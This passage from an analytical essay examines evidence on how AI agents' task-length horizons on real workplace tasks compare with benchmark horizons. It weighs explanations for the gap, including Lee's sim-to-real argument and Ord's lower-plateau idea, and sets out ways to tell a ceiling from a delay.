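The choice of an 80 percent success threshold matters more. OpenAI's agents finished nearly half of the tasks lasting two to four hours, so a horizon at 50 percent success would probably be a couple of hours rather than 12 minutes. Their success rate fell by only 34 percentage points when tasks were about 14 times as long. Task length apparently explains little of why the agents fail, and something else causes failures even on short tasks. The requests may have been unclear, or the agents may have lacked information that any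 employee would have.

One of the objections Naam answers is that some delegated tasks are impossible. METR removes or repairs test tasks that turn out to be broken, but office tasks aren't screened this way. If one task in ten were impossible at every length, the invented model's 50 percent horizon would fall from 64 to 49 minutes, and its 80 percent horizon would fall from 13 to 6. If more than one in five were impossible, it would have no 80 percent horizon, however capable it was.

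Naam's conclusion still holds as a practical warning that someone who needs work to be right four times out of five cannot yet rely on models for the long tasks they appear to handle in benchmark charts. But a factor of 33 is probably too high an estimate of how much less competent models are outside tests.

### Why hard-to-check work might lag

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) offers a mechanism in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, starting from the "sim-to-real gap", the difference between how a robot performs in simulation and in the world. A company called Figure taught a robot to walk in simulation, and the skill transferred to a real robot without changes. The floor stays still, so it is easier to simulate than the forces between a hand and a hammer. Hammering a nail transfers badly because a small error in simulating those forces can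 teach the robot a technique that only works in simulation.

Lee argues that training environments can reproduce Go, programming and mathematics almost perfectly because their rules are exact. For example, a proof that a checker accepts will usually satisfy a mathematician. Most white-collar jobs are harder to reproduce because they involve clients, colleagues and opponents whose reactions nobody can simulate well. For these jobs, developers have to pay people for examples or let an unreliable system learn on the job, and both are slow.

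Lee's argument explains why AI has progressed faster in some kinds of work than in others. It explains OpenAI's own figures less well. Programmers can usually test inference code on a computer, yet agents failed at most of the complex tasks, so difficulty and missing context must matter too. The argument also depends on competence spreading little beyond the environments where developers can train models. If training on mathematics also makes a model better at helping lawyers, developers don't need to simulate a law firm.

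Lee's account implies slow and expensive progress rather than a limit. Toby Ord goes further, suggesting that hard-to-check tasks follow a separate curve, which levels off lower than the one for checkable tasks. If so, the past two years of progress in mathematics and coding would be the wrong basis for predicting progress on hard-to-check tasks. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They also expect organizations to adapt slowly, so that even capable models would take a long time to change most jobs.

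Anthropic's 2026 account of its models' progress treats checkable skills and fuzzier ones as improving together. The rising grades METR gave for test design fit this view, as do the experiments in which training on mathematics somewhat improved conversation. But Anthropic sells these models, and both kinds of skill could also have improved so far because developers worked on them at the same time.

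These positions are closer than they sound. The gap between test performance and performance in real work can widen while both improve, if one improves faster. Skills can also improve together for years before one levels off. Only Ord's suggestion implies that successive models will stop improving before they can do some kinds of work, and current data barely test it.

### Telling a ceiling from a delay

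If performance on open-ended work follows the same trend as test performance, only later, the gap can be expressed as a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so workplace horizons would be 18 months behind at one doubling every 3.6 months, or almost three years behind at the older rate of one every seven months.

Naam reports that OpenAI's workplace horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends would predict, which is evidence against a constant delay. But four months allows only about one doubling, and the mix of tasks was changing. Growth looks faster around 50 percent success. If success falls with task length as steeply as it does for the invented model, the rise from 23 to 46 percent since March equals about 1.7 doublings, not far from METR's pace. Agents may be getting better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable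 on short ones.

Even with clean data, it would take time to tell how progress on open-ended work compares with progress on checkable tests. The next table shows three invented futures. In all three, the horizon on checkable tests starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, while the horizon on open-ended work starts at one hour. In the first, open-ended work stays 16 months behind the tests. In the second, its horizon doubles only every eight months. In the third, its horizon can never pass four hours.

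| Months from now | Checkable tests (hours) | Constant delay (hours) | Slower growth (hours) | Ceiling at four hours (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 64 | 4 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 256 | 16 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 64 | 8 | 3.8 |

A constant delay would be recognizable within a year, because the ratio between the two horizons would stay at 16. Slower growth and a ceiling would be almost impossible to tell apart for well over a year, and the system with the ceiling would be ahead for the first eight months. A widening gap alone is therefore not evidence of a ceiling.

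The most useful data would come from a fixed set of real tasks that a company keeps secret and gives to every new model, along with the documents and background an employee would have. Graders should not know whether a person or a model did the work. They should also grade work by professionals, because if they accept only 85 percent of it, a model that levels off at 85 percent has reached the limit of the grading rather than the limit of its competence. OpenAI already has such tasks, and rerunning the ones from March on its current models would keep changes in what people delegate from affecting the comparison.

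A second comparison would isolate the effect of whether a task can be checked automatically. Researchers could pair tasks that need the same knowledge and take people about the same time, one with an automatic check and one without. For example, they could pair fixing a slow program with deciding which of several slow programs is worth fixing. If models lag equally on both, missing context or difficulty is a more likely cause than the lack of an automatic check.

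Developers could also change the training to see whether it is what limits performance. If performance has levelled off and a better way of rewarding open-ended work raises it, the old training method was the limit, just as other limits shifted when researchers changed the details of reinforcement learning. If several different rewards, larger models and more practice all leave performance on the same tasks unchanged, while graders still accept far more of the professionals' work, Ord's lower plateau would become the best explanation.
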